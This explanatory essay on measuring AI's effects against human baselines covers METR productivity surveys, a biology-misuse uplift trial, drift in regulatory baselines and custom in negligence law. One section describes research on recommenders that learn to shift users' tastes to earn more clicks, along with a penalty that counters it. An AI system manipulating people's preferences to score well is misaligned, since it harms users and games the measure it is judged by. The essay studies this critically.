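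Records of work done with AI raise the same difficulty. Amy Deng of METR (2026) divided the estimated time a day's tasks would have taken without AI by the time they took with it. She measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message. For example, 12 such windows count as 2 hours, so if the work would have taken 6 hours without AI, the time savings factor is 3. She used 5,305 transcripts from METR's technical staff. METR describes the method as a way to find an upper bound on productivity gains. That fits the argument about new tasks, since a transcript exists only where somebody chose to use AI.

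### Asking people

Surveys are the cheapest way to estimate what people would do without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and managers. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

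Respondents' median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. For speed alone, the median was 3. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 in March 2027.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, although they had just done similar tasks both with and without it. The survey's respondents had to imagine doing the work without AI. METR also examined seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates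 than any other group. They may be better calibrated, but they may also have overcorrected for the earlier result.

The sample was not representative either. Many respondents came through METR's networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part.

People's estimates of what they would do without AI may become less accurate over time. A developer who took up AI agents seven months ago, the average in this survey, can still remember an ordinary week without them. After ten years, the same developer might misremember it, and someone new to the field would have no such week to remember. One of METR's ideas for a future survey is to take AI away from some respondents for a month. They could then answer from experience, but it would still be the experience of working without AI after getting used to it.

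### "Internet only" control groups

Studies of misuse often compare people who have an AI model with a control group that has only the internet. The largest such trial in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of the two groups. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, without anyone teaching them how.

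The control group could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked access on the study's laptops and network to chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging apps. They also did not allow participants to study the tasks at home.

The trial found no clear effect of AI on the main outcome, completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

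Experts misjudged how often the control group would succeed. In planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the control group would complete the sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12%, which was still almost twice the actual figure. But for growing cells, far more of the control group succeeded than the researchers had expected. A company that relied on expert opinion for its baseline could therefore set it much too high for one task and too low for another.

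### How clean is the control group?

In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI to study, in at most a quarter of the sessions. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, warns that people in a control group can easily use commercial AI tools "after hours". Participants in a drug trial, by contrast, usually can't get the treatment outside the trial.

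If a share c of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, the trial measures only (1 − c) times the true difference. With a true difference of 20 percentage points, the measured difference would fall to 19 points if 5% of the control group cheated, and to 10 if half did. Since people may not admit to cheating, the number who admit it is a minimum estimate of the number who cheated. When a trial is used to judge whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, this error is dangerous because it makes the model look less helpful than it is.

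*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a control group using the internet may get help from AI without looking for it, because search engines increasingly include AI and people use AI to write online content. It suggests restricting certain search engines or websites. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues left search engines available in the condition without AI, but acknowledged that search engines sometimes use AI internally.

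Researchers now have to construct search without AI. They can use a firewall to hide the AI summary at the top of the results, but they can't easily remove pages that people wrote with chatbots, or add the forum discussions that never took place because people asked a chatbot instead. The control group in the laboratory trial had the internet of 2025 without its AI tools, which differs from the internet that would exist now if nobody had built chatbots.

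The participants had changed too. About four-fifths were undergraduates, who may have used chatbots for much of their degree. Everyone also received four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group. This made the groups comparable, but it meant that even the control group had some experience with AI.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR (2026) that the world needs trials like this about twice a year, since four new frontier models came out during this one. He thinks the trial helped settle a major disagreement about how much novices can do without AI. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, although later trials could be quicker.

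Repeating the trial would show how much each generation of models adds to what people can do without them at that time. But each new control group would have lived with AI for longer, so the control groups would form a rolling baseline. If novices with AI stayed at 20% while the control group fell from 7% to 3%, the added help would appear to grow from 13 points to 17, even though the models had not improved. Researchers could detect this by comparing each control group with the one from 2025, if the tasks and permitted websites were kept as similar as possible.

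### The natural course of people's preferences

Another approach is to use a model to predict what people would have done without the AI. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that choose which videos or posts to show people. A recommender built to maximise clicks over the long run can get more of them by changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy. If it does change them, it will score very well when judged by people's current tastes.

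Carroll and colleagues compare how a user's preferences change with how they would have changed without the recommender's influence, and they call the latter changes natural preference shifts. The ideal comparison would be with a person who could see all the available content and freely choose what to look at. Since nobody can do that, they use a person whose recommender picks items at random.

They estimate the natural course in three steps:

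1. They train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. From a user's history, the model infers the preferences that would best explain the next choice.
2. They let the model simulate a user with a random recommender. It draws a choice, adds this to the history, updates the preferences and repeats.
3. They run many such simulations and average the results.

Preferences and items are both lists of numbers, and the value of item x to a user with preferences u is their product, u · x. The distance between the user's actual preferences and the "safe" ones is:

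D = sum over time of the expected value of (uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ)

D is large if the user now enjoys what the recommender shows them but would not have enjoyed it with their natural preferences. The safe preferences can also be the ones the user had at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this version "very crude" because people's tastes change anyway, which is also the weakness of a fixed-date baseline.

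In training, the penalised recommender scores each item by the user's current preferences, their starting preferences and their natural preferences. Suppose one video scores 5, 1 and 2 on these measures, and another scores 4, 4 and 3. An ordinary recommender ranks the first video higher because it uses only current preferences. With equal weights, the penalised recommender ranks the second higher, because its scores add up to 11 and the first video's add up to 8.

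### What the simulation found

The experiment used simulated users because researchers cannot directly observe real people's preferences to check whether the model has inferred them correctly. The table shows the average score over a series of interactions for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
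|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pleased its users most, but it also changed them most, driving their tastes towards one region. Judged by their natural preferences, its choices had negative value. With the penalty, it scored about 30% lower on current preferences, but users' preferences stayed much closer to their natural course.

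Carroll and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a model learned from past interactions, as a company would have to do. The penalised recommender still scored higher, but the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.2, when the true figure was 3.4. The estimate was good enough to rank the two recommenders but would have been a poor basis for a numerical threshold. If the threshold had been a minimum total of 5, the harmful, unpenalised recommender would have passed.

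The method requires the designer to know how preferences turn into choices, although a moderately wrong assumption about this did little harm in the tests. It also requires records from recommenders varied enough for the model to predict the effect of one that isn't in them. The simulated users followed a fairly simple rule, and Carroll and colleagues had designed the environment to reward manipulation. Real people's tastes change for many reasons, such as changes in their beliefs about the world, and a model might need far more data to capture this.

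A random feed is also an odd substitute for having no recommender, because it removes the system's objective but still fills the user's screen with things they did not look for. Similarly, a navigation assistant that sent drivers down random streets would differ from having no assistant. Drivers would soon ignore it and might learn their way around faster than if they had never owned one.

Finally, any estimate of the natural course needs a starting point. If a company begins its simulation with users who have spent ten years with recommenders, it will estimate how their tastes would develop from now on, with any effects of those ten years already included in the starting point.

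### Records from before the AI arrived

When there is no need to simulate a person, old records are the simplest evidence of how people worked without AI. They don't depend on memory or require anyone to work without AI now. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculates that AI coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, but others at METR disagree.

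The result depends heavily on the assumption about lines of code. Becker and colleagues timed tasks agreed in advance because AI can make code longer without making it do more. Like any fixed-date baseline, the record also needs a correction for changes unrelated to AI, such as better computers or a different mix of projects. And programmers already had chatbots for the last part of 2021–2024.

### People who adopted late

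Places or people without AI can supply the missing correction, if they otherwise resemble those who have it. Suppose a neighbouring city never licensed the assistant, and its drivers' crossing time rose from 37 minutes to 39 over the same ten years. If both cities would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, the estimate for the first city is:

40 + (39 − 37) = 42 minutes

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works even if the cities started at different levels, provided their times would have changed in parallel without the assistant. If only the first city built its one-way system, the neighbour's figures cannot be used to measure those 2 minutes. The Polish study of endoscopists had no such comparison group.

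People who adopt late also differ from those who adopt early. METR's second trial lost the developers who expected the most from AI, and any group that still doesn't use it is likely to have the same bias. Its members may have jobs where AI is of little use, or be unusually skilled without it. The group also shrinks every year and is still exposed to AI. Drivers in the neighbouring city, for example, will meet visitors who follow the assistant, and some will install it themselves.

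A city can avoid much of this if it plans ahead and introduces the assistant district by district, in random order. The districts still waiting then provide a fair comparison, but only for the first few years, until the last district gets the assistant.

### People who keep practising

For longer periods, the city could pay a group of drivers to keep finding their own way. They would resemble the control group in a trial, except that they would never get used to the assistant. Volunteers would probably be people who enjoy navigating and are good at it. Suppose they took 39 minutes to cross town in the first year, when the average was 40, and 41 minutes in the tenth. They were a minute faster than average from the start, so adding their 2-minute increase to the original average again gives a baseline of 42 minutes.

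Choosing the group at random would be better, if the people chosen agreed to take part and stayed for ten years. METR's experience suggests that this would be difficult and would cost more as the assistant improved. Some professions might keep such a group for other reasons. For example, a hospital could have a few radiologists always read scans without AI so that it can cope if the AI fails. Those radiologists would practise more than their colleagues but see fewer of the mistakes that AI helps people notice, so their skill might differ slightly from what it would have been in a hospital without AI.

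### Simulated reference humans

A reference-human model is a computer program that imitates how a person would act, used instead of a group of people. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has used a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. The model predicts when such a driver would brake or swerve in a reconstructed traffic conflict, and engineers can compare this with what the automated car does.

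A model of a human driver avoids some problems of studying people, who may lose practice, refuse to take part or use a chatbot outside the study. Engineers can run the model on the same traffic conflict a thousand times, and they can test conflicts too dangerous to stage with real drivers. The choice of baseline is also explicit, because anyone can read which reaction times the model assumes.

But no driver is attentive all the time, so the model is closer to a standard for how people should drive than to a prediction of what they would do without AI. That standard is stricter than common practice, and a city might well prefer it, but the difference between the model and an automated car doesn't measure the car's effect on safety.

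A reference model also reflects the assumptions of the people who built it. Suppose engineers fitted one to recordings from before automated cars were common. If other drivers now leave more room because they have learned that automated cars stop suddenly, the model will be reacting to traffic it was not fitted to. Refitting it to new recordings would solve this, but those recordings include drivers who are used to automatic braking. The model would then slowly become a rolling baseline, and the change would be harder to notice because its code would stay the same.

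A driver's reaction to an obstacle is also one of the easier things to model, because it takes a second or two and depends little on what the driver has learned about the town. A model of route-finding would have to represent ten years of learning streets that many people never actually learned. Engineers could check that model only against people who still find their own way, so they would still need to study them.

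The city may get several estimates that disagree, such as 42 minutes from the neighbouring city, 41 from the volunteers and 44 from a model. The supplier will argue for 44, and a competitor that wants the licence withdrawn will argue for 41. If the city decides how to combine the estimates before it collects them, neither can choose the method based on its result.

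## Capping total change and deciding when the baseline may move

The city's estimates of how drivers would manage without the navigation assistant may never agree. Whichever estimate it uses, the city can also limit how far the baseline may move in total, without needing to know why drivers have changed.

### Comparing with the last baseline and the first

Under double comparison, the city tests each proposed baseline against both the previous baseline and the original. Suppose it accepts a new baseline only if it is at most 25% higher than the previous one and at most twice the original. The table applies this rule to the earlier growth model, in which the average delay starts at 2 minutes per trip and rises by 20% between reviews.

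| Review | Proposed baseline | Compared with the last | Compared with the first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 minutes | 1.2 times | 1.20 times | Accept |
| 2 | 2.88 minutes | 1.2 times | 1.44 times | Accept |
| 3 | 3.46 minutes | 1.2 times | 1.73 times | Accept |
| 4 | 4.15 minutes | 1.2 times | 2.07 times | Refuse |

Each step looks acceptable compared with the one before, and only the comparison with the first baseline rules out the fourth. The same comparison would reveal biocreep in a chain of drug trials. Comparing with the most recent baseline is still useful because it catches sudden jumps. Without it, the delay could double in a single year and the city would have to accept the result.

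After the refusal, the official baseline stays at 3.46 minutes, but the roads can still get slower. The assistant is allowed to cause delays of up to 1.5 times the baseline, or about 5.2 minutes. If other drivers keep matching the latest average, the actual average will gradually rise towards 5.2 minutes. A city that wants to keep actual delays below 4 minutes has to cap the assistant's limit, because capping only the baseline would still allow delays of up to 1.5 times that cap.

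Double comparison also works for lost ability. Suppose unaided travellers reach 90 of every 100 destinations at first and 2 fewer at each review, and the city caps the total fall at 5. The city accepts baselines of 88 and 86 but refuses 84, because the total fall would be 6. If the assistant may fall 2 below the baseline, it must always get people to at least 84 destinations. Under the rolling baseline, that minimum dropped to 68.

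As in the drug trials, overestimating the starting value makes every later test more lenient. If the city overestimates the original delay by half a minute, a cap of twice the estimate will be a minute too high.

### Anchoring part of the baseline

A cap does nothing until the baseline reaches it. Partial anchoring acts from the first review by mixing the original baseline with the current one:

bₜ = w · m₀ + (1 − w) · mₜ

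Here m₀ is the original typical impact, mₜ is the typical impact at review t, and w is the weight on the original, between 0 and 1. The AI may cause c times the result. In the worst case, it always does so and everybody else comes to match it, so the typical impact at the next review is:

mₜ₊₁ = c · (w · m₀ + (1 − w) · mₜ)

Each extra minute of typical delay now adds c(1 − w) minutes at the next review. If that factor is below 1, the additions shrink and the total levels off. If it is 1 or more, they never shrink and the delay grows without limit. The impact therefore stays bounded only if c(1 − w) < 1, which is the same as:

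w > 1 − 1/c

Setting mₜ₊₁ equal to mₜ gives the level at which the impact settles:

m* = c · w · m₀ / (1 − c(1 − w))

With c = 1.5, the weight on the original must be more than one-third. At w = 0.5, the delay goes from 2 minutes to 3, then 3.75, then about 4.3, and eventually settles at 6 minutes, three times the original.

| Weight on the original (c = 1.5) | Where the delay settles | Multiple of the original |
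|---|---|---|
| One-third | Nowhere; it rises by 1 minute per review | No limit |
| 0.4 | 12 minutes | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.6 minutes | 1.8 |
| 1 (fixed baseline) | 3 minutes | 1.5 |

A weight just above the minimum limits the delay in theory, but few cities would tolerate a sixfold increase. The share of trips that use the assistant doesn't change these figures as long as other drivers match the latest average. If only 40% of trips use it, the delay rises more slowly but still settles at 6 minutes, because the average stops rising only when an assisted trip causes no more delay than an ordinary one.

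When people lose an ability, any positive weight w on their original performance limits how far the baseline can fall. With w = 0.5, the baseline cannot fall below 45 destinations, even if nobody can find their way any more. That is a weak guarantee, but a fall in performance from 90 destinations to 70 is more likely, and it would lower the baseline only to 80.

Anchoring also limits how far the baseline rises when people improve. If new road signs raised unaided success from 90 to 98, the half-weighted baseline would rise only to 94, so the assistant would not have to match what people can now do on their own.

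### Loosening only by explicit decision

Under one-way updating, the threshold tightens automatically when people do better and loosens only when somebody with the authority to loosen it decides to. If the average delay fell from 2 minutes to 1.8, the assistant's limit would drop from 3 minutes to 2.7 at the next review. If the average rose to 2.4, the limit would stay at 3 until the city council voted to change it.

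This reverses the ratchet, but it can be too strict. With the earlier chance variation between 88 and 92 destinations, the baseline would settle at the best year, 92. Subtracting the city's permitted loss of 2 gives a floor of 90, so an assistant that gets people to 89 would fail, even though that is only 1 below the average of 90 that travellers reach alone. Averaging several years before each update removes most of this effect.

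Automatic tightening also brings back the supplier's incentive to cause as much delay as the standard allows. American air-quality regulators have faced a version of this problem in a programme that has capped change from a baseline for almost fifty years.

### The Clean Air Act's increments

The Clean Air Act sets national limits on air pollution. In 1977, Congress added a rule to keep industry from polluting places with cleaner air up to those limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2007) describes the rule's "increments" as the most that a pollutant's concentration may rise above an area's legally defined baseline.

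*Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2005) gives an example for small airborne particles, when the national limit was an annual average of 50 micrograms per cubic metre. An ordinary area that starts at 20 may add an increment of 17, so its ceiling is 37. In the most strictly protected areas, such as certain national parks, the increment is 4, so the ceiling from the same start is 24. An ordinary area that starts at 40 may add only 10, because the national limit still applies.

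The increment is a fixed amount added once to the first baseline, so it cannot compound as a percentage of the latest measurement would. eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* also requires a state to include a formal demonstration with any plan revision that would worsen the air relative to any baseline. But the ceiling does not tighten when the air improves, so if a factory closes, new polluters can use the room it leaves.

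This is nominally a cap on total change from a fixed starting point, but in practice the starting point moved. EPA first set a single baseline date for the whole country, 7 August 1977. A federal court struck this down in 1979 because Congress had tied each area's baseline to the first application for a major permit there. Pollution from smaller sources that started up before that application counted as part of the baseline, so a later application was likely to mean a higher ceiling.

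States could then reset the baseline by redrawing their areas. As Stensvaag describes, Massachusetts had one baseline date for nitrogen dioxide, set in December 1988. In 1991, it divided itself into 351 areas, one for each city and town. In 347 of them, no major applicant had yet triggered a new baseline, so pollution added since 1988 no longer counted against the increment. Suppose an area's concentration had risen from 20 to 25 in the meantime. Its next baseline would be 25, and with an increment of 17, its ceiling would be 42 instead of 37.

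At least 20 states resized their areas, and EPA did not refuse any request in more than 20 years. The agency usually called the changes uncontroversial or said they would make the increments easier to track. It did forbid states from drawing an area smaller than the zone affected by a major source. It defended its approach by arguing that states should be free to balance air quality against economic planning.

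Stensvaag (2006), in the second part of *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, reports that regulators rarely measured the baseline concentration, although the law seems to require it. Instead, the EPA calculated how much pollution known sources had added since the baseline date and used computer models to predict the effect on the air. Apart from the national limits, Stensvaag found no ceiling stated for any area in almost 30 years of official notices.

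EPA did this because it considered early monitoring equipment unreliable and because a year of measurements before every application delayed projects and cost companies money. The court had rejected a similar argument in 1979, holding that Congress wanted measurements used as a check on the models. Craig Oren, another legal scholar, adds that a company needs to know its obligations before it builds, so regulators can't easily change a permit when later measurements contradict the model. Stensvaag accepts this for existing permits but sees no reason to exempt the next applicant from using the measured figures.

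This record does not show how often the air became dirtier than the law intended. Stensvaag worked from regulations, official notices and legal decisions, which he acknowledges give only an impression, and violations were hard to count without stated ceilings. The programme has lasted. EPA later added increments for finer particles, and the eCFR shows that the rule was still in the federal code in July 2026. Its survival is evidence that a legal cap on total change can last, though a cap that rarely constrains anyone might last just as long.

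EPA also faced the incentive problem that comes with tightening. A company that closed old equipment before the baseline date lowered the baseline, and with it the ceiling. If the company waited until after that date, the closure made room for its own new plant. To encourage companies to clean up early, EPA began in 1980 to let some earlier reductions count as extra room. Stensvaag objects that this turns either the baseline or the increment into an adjustable number. The city could address the same problem by leaving the baseline alone and rewarding a supplier that reduces delays with, for example, a longer licence.

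The council can copy the fixed increment and avoid the rest. It would set one start date for every district, measure the baseline before the assistant arrives and publish the limit as a number of minutes. If it later divided the city into districts, each would keep the original date. Otherwise a district that joined after five reviews of unchecked growth would start from a baseline of about 5 minutes, and its cap of "twice the original" would be 10 minutes instead of 4.

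### One cap for many systems

An increment applies to a whole area, so every new factory there uses part of the same allowance. But a cap on an AI usually applies to one product. If five navigation assistants may each reduce the number of destinations people can find unaided by 3, the total loss could be 15 even if every supplier complies.

In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) argues for assessing AI systems together, as regulators now try to do with pollutants. Developers would have to consider which other systems their users already rely on, predict effects over time, and assess whether their product might push a population past a critical level. Governments would use existing surveys to track abilities such as sustained attention, and a review would start automatically if impact reached a set level.

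The proposal says effects might add up, amplify each other, or stay negligible until total exposure passes some level and then appear quickly. Separate caps are unreliable in all three cases, and a shared cap based on simple addition would work only in the first. If two assistants each reduce the number of destinations travellers visit by 3 when used alone, but reduce it by 10 when used together, a shared cap of 8 would wrongly allow both because their separate effects add up to only 6.

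Šucha presents this as a theory to test, citing studies that link satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory, but calls the effects on whole populations speculative and gives no figure for a critical level. The first phase would last about three years and be limited to measuring baselines and checking for a connection between exposure and ability. If none appeared, the case for strict controls would weaken.

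A shared cap can also favour whoever uses it first. Stensvaag imagines two companies that both want to process shale in the same area. The first to get a permit might welcome an overly strict ceiling, since it could keep the second out. The first AI supplier in a city would have the same advantage, unless the council divided the allowance in advance or made existing suppliers reduce their shares when a new one arrived.

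### When change is progress

All these rules treat the starting point as a standard, and people have often been right to leave a starting point behind. The argument from progress against a frozen baseline runs as follows:

1. A frozen baseline counts every lasting departure from earlier behaviour as impact.
2. Literacy and calculators brought large, lasting departures. People who can write things down have less need to memorise them, and people with calculators do less arithmetic in their heads.
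3. A cap on total change would therefore have stopped literacy and calculators from spreading beyond some point.
4. Their spread was good on the whole.
5. A rule that would have stopped changes this good is a bad rule for AI.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what the baseline measures and which changes count as impact. If the baseline measures how many sums people get right with the tools they have, calculators count as a gain, and an impact measure that ignores gains would not penalise them. The premise is true if the baseline measures unaided ability, or if the impact measure counts any change, as attainable utility does.

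The third premise confuses using a baseline to set a standard for the assistant with using one to measure its impact. The city's floor of 88 destinations is a standard for the assistant, so drivers may forget any number of streets as long as the assistant still gets them to 88 destinations. Similarly, a school could stop teaching long division and still require that its calculators make no more mistakes than a careful clerk once did. A frozen baseline blocks progress only when the drivers' forgetting is itself counted as the assistant's impact. Even then, a cap limits only what an AI may bring about without permission, and people could have given permission for calculators.

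The fourth premise is hard to deny, but nearly everyone who now affirms it learned to read as a child. This does not make them wrong, because literacy served aims people had before they could read. Someone who could not read a contract, for example, already had a reason to want to know what it contained. The premise is much weaker when a change can be defended only by tastes that the change itself produced.

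The fifth is based on changes that turned out well. Šucha gives the example of low levels of lead, which regulators once considered acceptable and researchers later linked to cognitive harm in children. A cap on total exposure would have prevented some of that harm. Because the rule has to work before anyone knows how a change will turn out, it should be judged on both good and bad changes, including how long it would have delayed literacy and how much lead exposure it would have prevented.

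The objection therefore succeeds against a baseline that nobody may ever change. It does not support a rolling baseline, under which the lead would have become as acceptable as the literacy. We still need a way to tell which losses of ability people should stop counting as damage.

### Four tests for accepting a change

One candidate is the judgement of people who know both ways of life. A driver who found their own way for twenty years and has used the assistant for five can compare the two, which a newcomer cannot. But that driver is comparing the assistant with unaided driving as it feels now, after five years out of practice. Such judges also die out within a generation or so, and they speak only for themselves, so they may approve of a system that sends traffic past other people's houses.

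The test can also reject good changes. People who have spent decades mastering a skill know its value best, but they also have the most to lose when it stops mattering. If the city had asked only its taxi drivers, it might never have licensed an assistant.

Reversibility seems a more objective test, because the city can switch the assistant off in one district and time how long drivers take to recover, but it rejects some good changes and accepts some harmful ones. The change in the Norwegian endoscopists' behaviour would pass, since they showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI. Literacy fails, because a literate adult can't decide to stop being able to read, and a society that tried to go back would lose most of its records. If radiologists stopped looking at scans for a year, the patients whose tumours they missed would not fully recover, yet the change could still pass because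 the radiologists' own habits might return once they resumed.

A change that each person could reverse alone can still be irreversible for everyone together. Any one driver could relearn the streets in a few months, but if all the city's drivers tried, they might find that nobody had maintained the signs or printed a map for ten years. Reversal may also get slightly harder every year, and a council that compares its difficulty only with the previous year's would miss the decline. The council would have to compare the time needed with the first year's figure, as in double comparison.

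Under a third test, losing an ability is acceptable if the ability matters only when the tool is absent. In the earlier example, travellers reach 95 destinations with the assistant and 70 without it, down from 90. If the assistant is unavailable for 1% of trips, they reach an average of 94.75 (0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 70). They are better off than before as long as it is unavailable for less than a fifth of trips. This is probably the best defence of calculators, which are cheap, reliable and nearly always at hand.

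The calculation goes wrong when supervising the tool requires the skill it replaces. A radiologist who can't find a tumour unaided can't easily notice that the software has missed one, so the skill matters most while the tool is running. The average also leaves out what happens if the assistant fails for everyone at once. One lost driver can ask for directions, but if every driver is lost on the same morning, the roads jam. Some people also value knowing their own town, whether or not it helps them find their way.

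The last test is whether the AI brought about the endorsement. If a recommender has shifted its users' tastes, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, their approval may be weak evidence that the change was good. But people's endorsement of something is almost always influenced by the thing itself. Reading, for example, shapes how readers think about books. If any such influence disqualifies an endorsement, literacy fails this test too. If only manipulation does, somebody has to distinguish it from honest experience. An endorsement that owes nothing to the AI can also be unsound, for example if it comes from the supplier's advertising or an employer's demand for speed.

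This test also conflicts with the first. Only people who have used the assistant know both ways of life, but it may have shaped their views. To reduce the conflict, the city can ask residents before the assistant arrives what loss they would accept, then ask again later in districts that adopted it and districts that did not. If the answers changed only where people used it, the council would have reason to investigate, though the cause might only be that users had learned something.

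The tests are more useful to the council as evidence than as a formula for making the decision. Requiring a change to pass every test would mean rejecting literacy, while requiring only one pass could mean accepting radiologists who sign off scans without looking at them, because that change would be easy to reverse.

### Custom in negligence law

Courts have long treated ordinary behaviour this way. Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and defendants often argue that everyone in their trade does what they did. The best-known American answer to this argument is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

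In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. A radio station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after their masters received a report or saw another tow head for shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios, which belonged to the masters, did not work. Most tug owners did not supply radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had done no less than its competitors.

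The court held the tugs liable. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually common care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The case is famous for the principle that even a universal practice can be careless, but the court did not need that principle to decide it, because Hand found that there was no custom about radios. One company supplied them and the others left it to their crews.

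Later courts have largely followed it. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms. Meeting an industry standard was almost never conclusive, and breaching one was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts also ask whether a standard reflects what people knew at the time, which ties the baseline in each case to a date. The survey covers a fairly small set of cases, and Hurwitz and Lu disclose that they researched and drafted it with ChatGPT's help, so the general pattern deserves more weight than the finer distinctions.

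Anyone setting an impact threshold could likewise treat current human behaviour as evidence of what is acceptable, but not as the final answer. If radiologists working unaided now find 78 tumours where they used to find 85, the hospital still has to decide whether 78 is good enough. Hand's principle mostly made standards stricter than custom, because the trade had been slow to adopt a useful device. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a trade may adopt the device quickly but be slow to maintain the skills needed to check it.

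Medicine is the main exception. In malpractice cases, courts defer much more to what doctors normally do, so a change in practice can quickly change the legal standard. Hurwitz and Lu describe how this happened with X-rays. Doctors were wary of them at first, but within a few years of their demonstration in 1895, courts were admitting X-ray images as evidence. Surgeons were then advised to take images in difficult cases to protect themselves, and imaging soon became standard practice.

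AI could follow the same path. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke suggests that jurors may come to see following an AI's recommendation as the reasonable choice, even when it departs from the traditional standard. For now, she considers it safest for doctors to use AI to confirm their own judgement. If jurors do change their minds, a doctor who keeps practising without AI could face a legal risk, and fewer doctors would maintain the skill of working without it.

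Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a problem with some scholars' proposal to call an AI negligent if it makes more errors than competent professionals. If nearly all competent doctors diagnose an illness with the same model, their error rate is the model's error rate, so the model can never do worse than the standard, however many patients it misdiagnoses. For general-purpose systems, there may be no human comparison at all. If an AI that runs a whole house causes a fire, it is unclear which group of people to compare its record with.

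Ramakrishnan proposes judging the developer's care in releasing the model, rather than whether the model behaved like a reasonable person. This avoids the circularity, because a court can examine what tests the developer ran and which precautions were available without knowing how doctors now perform on average. A city could similarly require the supplier, as a condition of its licence, to monitor travellers' unaided skill and act if it falls, whatever the current baseline is.

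### Who should decide

Courts are badly placed to control a moving baseline by themselves. They act after someone is harmed and sues, but a threshold can loosen without harming any identifiable person. For example, the fall in the city's floor from 88 destinations to 68 would not give anyone grounds to sue. Ramakrishnan also warns that the risk of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their findings could be used against them. He concludes that government institutions or neutral outside experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

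The supplier knows most about the assistant but profits from a looser threshold. Users bear many of the consequences, but those who depend on the assistant may find any restriction intolerable, and the people who walk through the old town may not use it at all. Experts can establish how far unaided skill has fallen, but whether the fall is acceptable also depends on what residents value.

A sensible arrangement would separate the measurement from the decision. An independent office would measure delays and unaided success, compare both with the first year's figures and publish the results. If the supplier wanted a lower floor, it would have to justify the change, using the four tests as a guide to what evidence to present. The elected council would then hear from residents who don't use the assistant as well as those who do, vote on a specific number and record its reasons. The council should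 not rely on the supplier's own AI to summarise the evidence, because the fourth test would apply to the council too.

A formal decision can still be careless. EPA also had to approve each state's request explicitly, and it never refused one. A council whose voters have all forgotten the streets would be under similar pressure to agree. As a safeguard, each loosening could expire after, say, five years, so that the original floor returns unless the council votes again. If the council did nothing, the threshold would then tighten, rather than loosen as it does under a rolling baseline. The council would need to give suppliers time to improve before the old floor took effect, because withdrawing the assistant overnight would strand the travellers who depended on it.
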